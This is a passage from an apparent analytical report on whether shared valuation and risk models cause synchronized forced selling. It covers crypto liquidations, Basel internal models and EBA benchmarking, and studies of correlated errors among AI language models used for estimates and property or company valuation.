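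American insurance regulators then stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities. From late 2009 they used loss estimates for each security from one supplier, the asset manager PIMCO. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers afterwards became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. Forced selling fell even though the whole industry had moved to one model. This was probably because the new rules no longer demanded a buffer against unexpected losses, and so required less capital. In this case, the way the rule used the estimates affected synchronized sales more than the number of firms sharing them.

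### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges come closest to a system in which software both values collateral and sells it. Their main product is the perpetual future, a contract that tracks the price of a coin and never expires. A trader posts collateral worth a fraction of the position, and the exchange's software revalues both continuously. If the trader's collateral, after losses, falls below a minimum, the software closes the position at once, without giving the trader a day to find cash or having a person review the valuation.

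On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and share and crypto prices fell. Within a day, exchanges forcibly closed, or liquidated, about $19 billion of positions held by some 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The true figure is uncertain because Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). Still, *Signals and Spoils* (2026) describes it as the largest day of liquidations in crypto history, measured in dollars. On another exchange, Hyperliquid, the losing positions were too large to sell in the normal way, so its software also closed profitable traders' positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total closed this way at about $2.05 billion.

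All of this followed a real fall in prices. Binance then added an error of its own by valuing some of its customers' collateral largely from trading on its own exchange. This collateral included USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, and WBETH, which can be exchanged for a set, slowly rising amount of the cryptocurrency ether. According to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance while it traded at about $0.99 on two other markets.

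A trader with 100,000 USDe of collateral and a $20,000 loss on a position might have needed at least $50,000 to keep the position open. At the outside price, the trader would have had $79,000 after the loss. At Binance's price, the trader would have had $45,000, so the software would have closed the position.

Binance's formula for WBETH mixed two prices, but this did not help because both came from Binance's own order books. Binance (2025) gave a 20% weight to the token's price in USDT, a dollar-linked coin, and 80% to its price in ether multiplied by the price of ether in USDT. Suppose ether trades at $3,800 and one WBETH can be exchanged for 1.08 ether, making it worth $4,104. If forced selling on Binance pushes WBETH to $2,000 in both markets, both parts of the formula give $2,000. Binance had announced on 6 October that it would use the official exchange ratio instead, which would have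 given $4,104 in this example. It brought the change forward to 11 October, the day after the crash.

The wrong prices did not start the crash. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports Binance's account that the market bottomed at 21:20–21:21 UTC and the tokens' prices collapsed after 21:36. A later Binance review, as summarised by the competing exchange MEXC, found that about 75% of the day's liquidations had happened by 21:36. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hyperliquid data support the timing, since forced closures there were concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21. The wrong prices could therefore have caused at most about a quarter of the liquidations. The $283 million Binance paid affected customers is a rough guide to the losses it accepted responsibility for.

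*Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, gives tokens like USDe a larger role, arguing that their design turned an outside shock into a spiral of forced selling within crypto. Market makers, the firms that quote prices to buy and sell, also withdrew. White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, reports that some critics accused them of coordinating this, while others saw ordinary caution in a volatile market. As in August 2007, prices moved furthest when market makers were absent.

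The fall in USDe's price on Binance led to forced sales there but triggered no mass liquidation of USDe collateral on the lending platform Aave, which used a different price source and valued USDe at the price of USDT. Aave did liquidate other loans as crypto prices fell, including 886 on a single network, according to *Signals and Spoils*. If USDe had really lost its backing, Aave would have kept lending against a worthless token as if it were worth a dollar.

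If Aave and other lenders had taken their price from Binance, an error in one exchange's order book would have spread across the market. Binance could correct its formula within a day because the tokens, unlike thinly traded bonds and buildings, had an official exchange ratio or a stated dollar value that it could use instead.

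## Did the Basel rules make banks' risk models alike

The firms in those cases mostly adopted a shared formula by choice or habit. Banks have had less freedom because the Basel accords prescribe part of how they measure risk. Since January 1998, a bank has been able to calculate the capital it needs against trading losses with an *internal model*, its own risk model approved by its supervisor. Every bank's model has to meet the same standards, and critics soon warned that this would lead banks to sell together. Data that banks have reported since then show whether firms measuring the same risks under the same rules get the same answers.

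### The warning

Avinash Persaud's essay *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, which won a prize in 2000, describes banks that cap their daily value at risk (VaR) at a fixed dollar amount. VaR rises when prices swing more widely, or when assets that used to move separately start to move together, so a bank can breach its cap without buying anything. It then has to sell.

In Persaud's example, several banks have followed one another into Korean property and British technology shares, which have little to do with each other. Bad news hits the technology shares, and the banks that own the most of them exceed their risk caps. They cut risk by selling both assets, so both prices fall and the two markets start to move together. This raises the estimated risk of banks that own less of either asset, and they sell too. If only one or two banks used such a cap, it would protect them with little harm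 to anyone else. Persaud argued that the same cap becomes dangerous when every bank uses it and the banks own the same things.

*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) argued more broadly that risk models treat market risk like the weather, which a forecast can't change. But market volatility comes from what traders do, including how they respond to forecasts. On ordinary days their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar risk models may take the same defensive steps, and each sale then adds to the next bank's estimated risk.

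Daníelsson and colleagues also argued that the firms most willing to take risk would normally buy when a price falls, but a VaR rule may stop them. In simulations by some members of the group, prices fell further and took longer to recover under VaR regulation, and a market that would otherwise have survived could collapse. The group's real-world example was October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and they all tried to get out at once. That example shows the danger of similar positions more clearly than the danger of similar models.

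The same paper criticized common VaR methods for giving inconsistent estimates for the same asset. This is compatible with the warning, because banks' estimates can be far apart and still rise on the same day, and the warning requires only that they rise together.

### What Basel fixed and what it left open

The trading rule asked each bank for the loss that its portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time over ten trading days. The bank had to use at least a year of price history, and it could calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Apart from an extra charge for risks specific to individual securities, the requirement was

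capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and *k* × the average VaR of the last 60 trading days

where *k* was at least 3. Supervisors could raise it to 4 if a bank's losses exceeded its VaR too often. The bank chose how to simulate price changes, how much history to use beyond the minimum, which risks to include, and how to value each instrument.

Basel II, which regulators agreed in 2004, extended internal models to loans and fixed much more of the calculation. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD). Under the advanced version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose after a default (LGD). It then has to put these numbers into a formula that is the same everywhere:

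capital per unit lent = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √*R*) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

N gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The formula assumes that a single factor, the state of the economy, makes borrowers default together, and *R* sets how strongly each borrower depends on it. The term that starts with N is the default rate in a bad year of the kind expected once in a thousand years.

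Suppose two banks each lend 100 to the same company for two and a half years, and both expect to lose 45% after a default. If one bank puts the company's PD at 1%, the formula gives a default rate of 14.0% in the very bad year and a capital requirement of 7.4. If the other puts it at 2%, the figures are 19.0% and 9.2. The banks estimate PD themselves, but the rules set *R*, which is between 12% and 24% for most corporate loans. If companies default together more than the formula assumes, every bank using it holds too little capital. The rating agencies made a similar error with mortgage securities before 2008, but the Basel rules require banks using the formula to share the assumption.

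The Basel rules imposed a common model of how loans default together, but left banks to supply the inputs for loans and do most of the modelling for trading.

### The first test, in 1998

The trading rule had been in effect for eight months when Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998 and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. Some commentators blamed VaR for the selling that followed.

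Jorion (2002), in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, tested part of this claim by calculating the Basel requirement for unchanged positions in shares, Treasury notes and the dollar–Deutschmark exchange rate from 1980 to 2001. The requirement moved too slowly to cause panic selling. For example, a bank whose VaR has been steady at 10 needs capital of 30. If its VaR doubles overnight, the next day's requirement is only 30.5, because just one of the 60 days in the average has changed. The requirement reaches 40 after 20 trading days and 60 after 60. Yesterday's VaR would determine the requirement only if it rose to more than 3.1 times its previous level. VaR also rises slowly, because it uses at least a year of history. For American shares, the requirement under one common method peaked at the end of November 1998, when the crisis was over.

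Jorion added that banks held far more capital than the rules required, so a higher requirement would not have forced them to do anything. This is strong evidence that the capital rule did not cause the selling. It is weaker evidence about the caps in Persaud's example, because banks apply those to each day's VaR, not to a 60-day average. Jorion answered that the rules also required banks to use the same slow-moving VaR to manage their risks.

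In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2005), Jorion looked for the similar positions that the warning depends on. Banks keep their positions secret, so he used the quarterly trading revenues of 11 large American banks from 1995 to 2003. If the banks held the same assets, their revenues should have risen and fallen together. The average correlation between two banks' revenues was 0.163. Among the categories of trading, equities had the highest average, at 0.149. Changes in the banks' VaR-based capital charges from 1998 to 2003 had an average correlation of −0.033, close to zero. In the third quarter of 1998, the banks' combined charges rose by only 4.5%.

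These figures are less reassuring about the largest banks than about the average one. JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America held 69% of the group's trading assets, and their revenues had a correlation of 0.709. Jorion's average gives a pair of small regional banks the same weight as these two, although the small banks' selling would hardly move a market.

Quarterly revenue is also an imprecise measure because it includes fees and interest, which come in whether or not the bank's positions do well. It also hides gains and losses that reverse within the quarter, as most of the simulated hedge fund losses of August 2007 did within a week. Jorion acknowledged that quarterly figures could mask risk and that the period was too short to show whether correlations rise in extreme conditions.

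The steady capital charges are also hard to interpret because a bank can keep its VaR steady by selling. If volatility doubles a bank's VaR and the bank sells half its positions to get back under its cap, its reported VaR at the end of the quarter is unchanged, even though the bank has done what Persaud feared. Jorion noted that banks might have cut their positions in 1998, but he could not tell from his data whether they had.

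### What the daily figures add

In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001), Berkowitz and O'Brien used confidential daily data on six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The correlations between the banks' daily trading profits were positive but mostly below 0.2. They roughly doubled over five-day periods, perhaps because shocks reached different markets on different days and banks could delay reporting some losses. The banks' VaR figures showed no common pattern, and the correlations between them were negative as often as positive.

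The VaR models did fail at the same time, though. They were usually too cautious: a 99% VaR should fall short about five times in 500 trading days, and only one bank had more than three such days. Yet nearly all the shortfalls came between August and October 1998, and at two of the banks the average shortfall was more than twice the normal daily variation in profit. Models that are independent on ordinary days, and too cautious on average, can still be wrong together in a crisis. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that a simple statistical model of each bank's past profits, with no information about its current positions, adjusted to changes in volatility much better than the banks' own models did. Jorion attributed this to the Basel rules, which he said required banks to use slow models. If he was right, the rules made the models alike in how slowly they adjusted, which reduced sudden selling but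 also made them all slower to reflect rising risk.

A later study, *Estimating Bank Trading Risk* (O'Brien and Berkowitz, 2007), used data on the same six banks, in some cases up to 2003, to estimate how each bank's revenue responded to exchange rates, share prices, interest rates and credit conditions. The daily revenues of any two banks had a correlation between 0.03 and 0.42. The banks often had opposite exposures to the same market, so one gained when another lost. The exception was interest rates, where nearly all the banks had small positions that gained when rates fell, and these positions tended to grow and shrink together. All six banks nevertheless had unusually low revenues in late 1998, though the losses came from different markets at different banks.

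Banks' opposite exposures considerably weaken the warning about synchronized selling. If volatility doubles, every bank's VaR may rise enough to make it reduce risk, but a bank that has bet on a falling price reduces risk by buying. As O'Brien and Berkowitz pointed out, a jump in VaR across banks doesn't have to push the price in one direction.

Collateral is less reassuring, because a borrower who pledges a bond normally owns it and loses money when its price falls. If ten lenders mark the bond down together, the borrowers who have to act will be trying to sell, and no other borrowers will have to buy. The low correlations among banks in 1998 are therefore evidence that common rules can leave firms with different positions, but weaker evidence that a common markdown would be harmless.

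### The same portfolio, different answers

A bank's VaR depends on both its model and its holdings. Regulators can separate the two by asking many banks to measure the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio.

In 2013, the Basel Committee had more than a dozen large banks run their models on the same hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the capital implied by the models ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the gap arose because supervisors had set a higher capital multiplier, *k*, for some banks.

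The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed banking rules for the European Union, now runs a similar exercise every year. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banking groups with an approved internal model for trading risk. The EBA ranks the banks' answers for each portfolio from lowest to highest, takes the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up, and divides their difference by their sum. If those values are 86 and 114, the dispersion is 28/200, or 14%. The last column of the table converts the average dispersion into a gap like the one between 86 and 114.

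| What the banks estimated | Average dispersion | Higher bank's answer if the lower bank's is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of credit instruments | 1% | 102 |
| Value of equity instruments | 2% | 104 |
| Value of interest-rate instruments | 3% | 106 |
| Value of currency instruments | 3% | 106 |
| Value of commodity instruments | 14% | 133 |
| VaR | 14% | 133 |
| VaR in a stressed period | 27% | 174 |
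| Losses from defaults and downgrades | 43% | 251 |

The first five rows are marks, so they are the most relevant to valuation engines. Banks largely agree on what an instrument is worth today and disagree much more about how much it could lose. Their agreement on value doesn't suggest a shared error, because most of the instruments are standard and have market prices to check against. The exercise provides little evidence about thinly traded corporate bonds or office buildings.

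Some of the measured disagreement has nothing to do with models. Dispersion for currency instruments fell from 19% in the previous exercise to 3%, mainly because the EBA clarified how banks should book one kind of contract. Some disagreement also comes from choices the rules allow, such as which stressed period a bank uses. Banks' results are closer together when the EBA compares only those that picked 2008–09.

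To remove differences in VaR method, the EBA also took a year of each bank's daily profits and losses on the test portfolios and calculated VaR from them in the same way for every bank. Dispersion was lower for most types of risk but still not negligible. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from how banks revalue the instruments each day and which risks they include. A lender that bought a different risk model but kept the same valuation engine would miss that source of diversity.

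Average VaR dispersion fell from 27% in the 2021 exercise to 14% in 2025. This could mean that the models have become more alike, that banks now submit cleaner data, or both.

None of these figures directly addresses Persaud's argument. Suppose that one bank's VaR for a portfolio is 4 and another's is 6, a dispersion of 20%, and each bank sets its cap a quarter above its usual VaR, at 5 and 7.5. If volatility raises both estimates by half, to 6 and 9, both banks have to sell even though they disagree about the level of risk. It would help if their estimates rose at different times, but the clearing houses' simultaneous margin increases in March 2020 suggest that different methods don't guarantee this. The daily profits that banks send the EBA could show whether their valuations of the same portfolio jump on the same days, but the EBA's published measures cover only how far apart the banks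 are.

### Estimates that suit the bank

Banks' loan models also differ, and some of the differences affect the capital ratios banks report. In July 2013 the Basel Committee reported a comparison of 32 banks' estimates for the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but some were consistently more optimistic than others. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the reported ratio by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the banks were within 1 point. Banks that ranked borrowers the same way could still report different ratios, because capital requirements depend on the level of each estimate.

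In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for a motive behind banks' risk estimates. They used syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower, so that each bank estimates the PD of the same company. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates, by up to a full percentage point across a whole portfolio. Their estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well. In the example above, a bank that could justify a PD of 1% instead of 2% would need almost a fifth less capital.

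These errors differ across banks but are not independent. If a recession leaves many banks short of capital, they all have the same reason to underestimate risk at the same time. A supervisor who saw only that the banks' estimates differed might mistake the differences for healthy diversity.

European supervisors have responded with common definitions, detailed guidelines and reviews of individual models. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) says the programme aims to reduce "unwarranted variability", meaning differences that don't reflect differences in risk. Between 2015 and 2024, banks' PD estimates moved closer together for some types of loan, while their LGD estimates showed no clear trend.

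The same report may have the best evidence that regulation makes estimates more alike. Banks also estimate default probabilities and losses for their published accounts, under less detailed rules. The table gives the standard deviation of the banks' average estimates as a percentage of their mean.

| Type of loan (advanced models) | PD for capital rules | PD for accounts | LGD for capital rules | LGD for accounts |
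|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40% | 74% | 32% | 49% |
| Home mortgages | 63% | 73% | 38% | 112% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 44% | 69% | 36% | 54% |

The accounting estimates vary more than the capital estimates in eight of the nine categories that the EBA compared, for both PD and LGD. Since the same banks make both sets of estimates, differences in their customers can't easily explain the gap. The capital rules narrow the range partly through minimum values, such as the 10% floor on mortgage LGD at the time, and required safety margins. These make the estimates more similar, but not necessarily the models that produce them. Accounting estimates are also supposed to react faster to the economy, which makes them vary more.

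### Cutting lending together without a shared model

Different models can still lead banks to cut lending at the same time. *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Paul Wachtel, 2016) showed this for German banks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The banks were moving their loans to internal models in stages, so one bank could have some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates of default probability and others with a fixed requirement. The recession raised those estimates, and capital requirements on the first group rose by 0.5 percentage points. Banks then reduced those loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the loans with fixed requirements.

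Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company, which makes it hard to argue that the banks were just avoiding worse borrowers. Each bank had its own model, but they cut lending together because the models were all responding correctly to a recession. Under the Basel formula, if a company's probability of default rises from 1% to 2%, a bank with only 7.4 of capital for the loan can lend about 80 instead of 100.

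This is a common shock followed by a common rule, and using many different models instead of one would have done little about it. It also concerns lending, which shrinks over months, whereas a collateral call can force a sale within days.

Estimates that adjust slowly reduce the effect. Capital rules require banks to base PDs on default rates over many years, and the EBA notes that since 2022 defaults on most types of household and small-business loans have risen, in some cases faster than the PDs. This is a warning to supervisors that a bank's model may be falling behind, but the delay can also help keep banks from all cutting lending at once. The slow margin formula for uncleared derivatives involved the same trade-off in March 2020.

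### Defect or protection

The EBA (2026) describes its benchmarking as a way to spot undue differences between models, promote best practice and keep competition fair. According to the monoculture argument, those same differences help protect against shared mistakes.

Supervisors have good reasons for their view. A capital ratio is of little use if two banks with identical loans report very different ones, and Plosser and Santos showed that weak banks can exploit the freedom to use their own models. But benchmarking can only compare banks with each other, because nobody can observe the true size of a once-in-a-thousand-year loss. Only banks far from the middle have to explain their estimates, even if the middle is wrong, so the easiest way to avoid questions is to move closer to the other banks. It is unclear how strong this pressure is in practice. The EBA says that supervisors had limited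 concerns and considered most deviations in the trading models justified, so banks can evidently be outliers without having to change.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Supervisors mainly want to remove persistent differences in the level of reported risk, such as one bank regularly reporting half as much as its competitors. Protection against synchronized selling comes from differences in timing and in the source of mistakes. In principle, a supervisor could press banks to stop understating risk while leaving them free to use different data, price histories and valuation methods. Benchmarks that compare only levels don't encourage such variety, and a bank could satisfy them most easily by buying the same model as its peers.

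### The 72.5% floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using internal models. These requirements are a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, in which safer assets count for less than their full value. Banks without approved models use the *standardised approach*, where regulators set the weights. Under the new limit, called the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

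If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at 60 and the standardised approach gives 100, the bank must use 72.5, which raises its minimum capital by about a fifth. Its models then have no effect on the total while their estimate stays below 72.5, so a recession that raised the estimate by 20%, to 72, would not change the requirement.

For banks at the floor, the regulators' weights become the shared model. This probably makes sudden joint retreats less likely, because most of the weights don't change with market prices. Banks' results also agree more closely under the main standardised method for trading risk, where the EBA found an average dispersion of 8%, compared with 14% for VaR. But any mistake in the weights affects every bank at the floor. If the weights are too low for some asset, those banks all have a reason to buy it, and their exposure can build up for years before anyone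 has to sell. Where the weights depend on credit ratings, a downgrade can raise the requirement at many banks together, as it did for American insurers in the early 2000s. The floor therefore probably reduces the risk that Persaud described but increases the kind of risk that the mortgage ratings created.

Banks were already relying less on internal models before the floor took full effect. In June 2025, internal models covered less than half of EU banks' loans and similar exposures, according to the EBA. The share was 57.6% at the largest institutions and 13.3% at smaller ones. The EBA plans to collect data only on the standardised approach in its 2026 trading exercise, according to a copy of the plans on RegAlert. That would stop, for at least that year, Europe's regular comparison of VaR models on identical portfolios, which is the best public record of whether the models are converging.

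The EU began applying the floor in January 2025 at 50%. It rises to 55% in 2026, 60% in 2027 and 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some loans until the end of 2032. The floor would not affect the bank in the example until 2028, when it reaches 65%. The United Kingdom's version starts on 1 January 2027 at 60% and also reaches 72.5% in 2030.

The United States had not put the Basel floor into force by December 2026. Its regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would also have ended the use of internal models for credit risk, and banks strongly opposed it. But since the mid-2010s the largest American banks have had to calculate their capital ratios using both their own models and the American standardised approach, and meet the minimum on the lower ratio. This works like a floor of 100% of the standardised approach, so the regulators' risk weights, rather than the banks' own models,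 already determine how much capital many of these banks need.

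## Do different AI models make the same mistakes

The EBA checks whether banks' risk models agree by giving every bank the same portfolios. Researchers test AI models similarly, by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Lenders get less protection from using different suppliers if the suppliers' models make the same mistakes. Most tests so far use exam questions, forecasts and rough estimates, and only a few involve valuing assets.

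### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both models knowing the right answer. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and correlated the differences between each model's ratings and a person's across models.

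| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumé ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions, or résumé–job pairs | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | Correlation of about 0.65 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% | Not applicable |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | No clear effect |
| Effect of sharing an architecture (the underlying model design) | +7.6 points | Not measured | Not measured |
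| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, accuracy affects how often models make the same mistakes far more than origin does. Two models from different developers, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, pick the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 52% for two models equally far below average. On Hugging Face, which lists open models, sharing both a developer and an architecture adds 14 points to this rate, almost three times the effect of accuracy. Changing supplier therefore adds some variety among open models, but much less among the best commercial ones.

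Part of the accuracy effect may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. Such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a weaker model's. Jo and colleagues found that hard questions also explain some of the agreement.

Models with different names can be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A lender would learn almost nothing by using one to check the other.

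Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, that share would have been 0.3%. Some of the gap is legitimate, because weak applicants should rank low on every list, but it also shows that firms choosing their models separately can still end up with rankings that are far from independent.

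### Errors in estimates and forecasts

A mark is a number that can be too high or too low, by a little or a lot. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open models on 529 questions that people can only answer with rough estimates (the classic example is the number of piano tuners in a city). Each model answered each question about 350 times, which let them separate its average error on a question from the random variation between its answers.

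The average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with astronomically large or small answers inflate that figure, and limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.64 and 0.67. Single answers had a correlation of 0.59 if they came from different models and 0.91 if they came from the same one. By the formula for the effective number of valuers, ten answers from ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent estimates, and ten answers from one model to about 1.1. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

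Several obvious ways to reduce these errors did little. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. Letting copies of a model revise their answers based on each other's shrank the spread of answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. A lender might mistake that agreement for confidence. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with using each model alone, but none of the 4,928 mixtures clearly beat the best single model.

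These questions are much harder than most valuations, where an engine usually has comparable sales to work from. The models got within the right order of magnitude only 12–34% of the time. They were also small by current standards. The correlations are therefore a warning about how models fail when they have little information, which applies more to valuing an unusual building than a standard flat.

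Larger commercial models show a similar pattern in forecasting, though the measurement is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had since been settled. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research.

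Some of that correlation comes from how the errors are measured. Suppose the best available evidence puts the chance of an event at 30%, and two forecasters whose mistakes are unrelated say 25% and 35%. If the event happens, their errors are −75 and −65 points. If it does not, they are +25 and +35. The errors move together almost perfectly because both forecasts are compared with the same unpredictable outcome. The three models did share a bias, since all of them gave "yes" too high a probability on average, but the average correlation of 0.77 overstates how much they had in common.

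Valuation tests have the same problem. Researchers usually judge an estimate against the sale price, which depends partly on how the buyer and seller bargained. If bargaining typically moves prices 7% from true value, two engines with unrelated 10% errors will appear to have errors with a correlation of 0.33.

The best models do not always make similar mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models had similar error patterns across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. Error correlation appears to depend on the task, so correlations measured on exam questions or forecasts are a poor substitute for those measured on collateral valuation.

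### Trading decisions and what a residual contains

The trading experiment by Ross and colleagues comes closer to finance. They showed seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model decided five times per scenario how much to buy or sell, and the researchers averaged its decisions.

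They then fitted a straight line for each model, relating its trades to the gap between price and value. Suppose one model's line predicts that it buys one unit for every $10 of underpricing. In a scenario where an asset worth $120 trades at $100, the line predicts that it buys two units. If the model buys three, the extra unit is its *residual*, the part of the decision that the price gap does not explain. If other models tend to buy more than their own lines predict in the same scenarios, the residuals are correlated. The seven models form 21 pairs, and each pair has one correlation across the 64 scenarios.

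The correlations were higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with a difficult general-knowledge exam and with a public ranking based on people's preferences, neither of which tests trading. Exam scores and whether the two models had the same provider together explained 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs. Using the ranking instead of the exam scores, the figure was 48%. Sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect. These correlations produce the variance floor mentioned earlier, about half of a single model's variance.

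A residual need not be a mistake. It includes each model's response to volatility and analysts' opinions, and trading less in a volatile market can be sensible. It also includes any nonlinear behaviour. If every model limits the size of its trades when the gap is very large, all the residuals will dip together in those scenarios, even if limiting the trades was wise. Ross and colleagues say the residual may include well-reasoned responses. Capable models may also just act more consistently, which raises the measured correlation without adding shared bias.

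The finding about providers is weak evidence that using different providers does not matter. The paper lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any seven of them form 21 pairs, of which only three share a provider. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the effect of capability is. Kim and colleagues, with many more models, found that the developer did matter, though only slightly on Helm.

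### Language models as property appraisers

In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to price 1,000 homes in each of four markets and to give a price range that should contain the true price 90% of the time. In the main comparison, the models received ten homes with known prices, chosen because they were nearby or had similar features. The benchmark was LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, trained on thousands of sales in each market.

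| Market | GPT-4o-mini: average error | LightGBM: average error | GPT-4o-mini: prices inside its range | LightGBM: prices inside its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County, United States | 18.6% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 90.5% |
| Flanders, Belgium | 31.7% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 90.5% |
| Barcelona, Spain | 18.4% | 15.6% | 40.3% | 86.2% |
| Beijing, China | 41.3% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 85.1% |

The information a model had mattered as much as the choice of model. When GPT-4o-mini received a market report and the ten nearest homes in King County, its average error fell to 13.9%, almost the same as LightGBM's. In general, though, the language models underused location and price changes over time.

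The models' price ranges were much worse than their price estimates. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's ranges were about $98,000 wide on average, compared with $316,000 for LightGBM. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, did better, but its ranges still contained only 3.6% to 64% of prices. A lender that sent valuations to a human appraiser only when the engine's range was wide would rarely send one. If it based haircuts on those ranges, the haircuts would be too low for most homes, and correcting them later would lead to collateral calls for many borrowers.

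Geerts and colleagues compared each model's estimates with actual prices, not with the other models' estimates, but their Beijing results suggest a shared error. All three language models missed by 40–41% on average, with a standard deviation of only 11 to 13 percentage points. Errors that large and uniform almost have to be in the same direction. A simple average of the ten comparable homes given to the models as examples missed by 38%, which suggests that the examples caused the error. Prices in Beijing had risen steeply, so older sales probably made the estimates too low. In a falling market, old sales would make valuations too high, and several models could then lower them at the same time once newer sales arrived.

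*MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer language models, each from a different developer, on estimating American rents and sale prices from a property's features. All five had lower average errors than LightGBM on rents (23–31% against 34%) but much higher ones on sale prices (155–199% against 77%). An underestimate can be off by at most 100%, so each of the five must have greatly overvalued some of the homes.

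Some of those sale prices may have been wrong, since even guessing the metropolitan area's median price gave an average error of 126%. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) found considerable overlap between the errors in property records sold by two American data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality. Brokers often buy data from each other, and an American antitrust settlement had required Cotality, then called CoreLogic, to share data with ATTOM's predecessor, RealtyTrac. Two suppliers could therefore train different models on the same wrong price, even if they bought their data from different brokers.

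### Company values and the human benchmark

Trirat and colleagues also tested how well the models could estimate the market value of small American companies from their accounts and other data. Such companies resemble the collateral behind some business loans. LightGBM and a similar tree-based method had typical errors of 50–53%. With only the basic data, the language models' typical errors ranged from 61% to 100%. Adding eleven standard indicators, such as profit margins and leverage, made all five language models less accurate but hardly changed the tree-based methods' accuracy. GPT-5.1's typical error rose from 66% to 73%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 61% to 88%.

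This is one of the few signs that language models from different developers respond badly to the same financial information. *MacroLens* reports each model's average accuracy but not the correlation between models' errors, so it does not show that they overvalue the same companies. If two models each have an average error of 70%, the errors could come from the same companies or from entirely different ones.

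Human analysts disagree widely about such valuations. Song and Bai (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, graded financial models that different analysts had built for the same company against one another, and the median score was only 0.33. If lenders replaced those analysts with a few language models, they could lose much of this variety. But as with banks' estimates of default risk, disagreement among analysts does not prove that their errors are unrelated.

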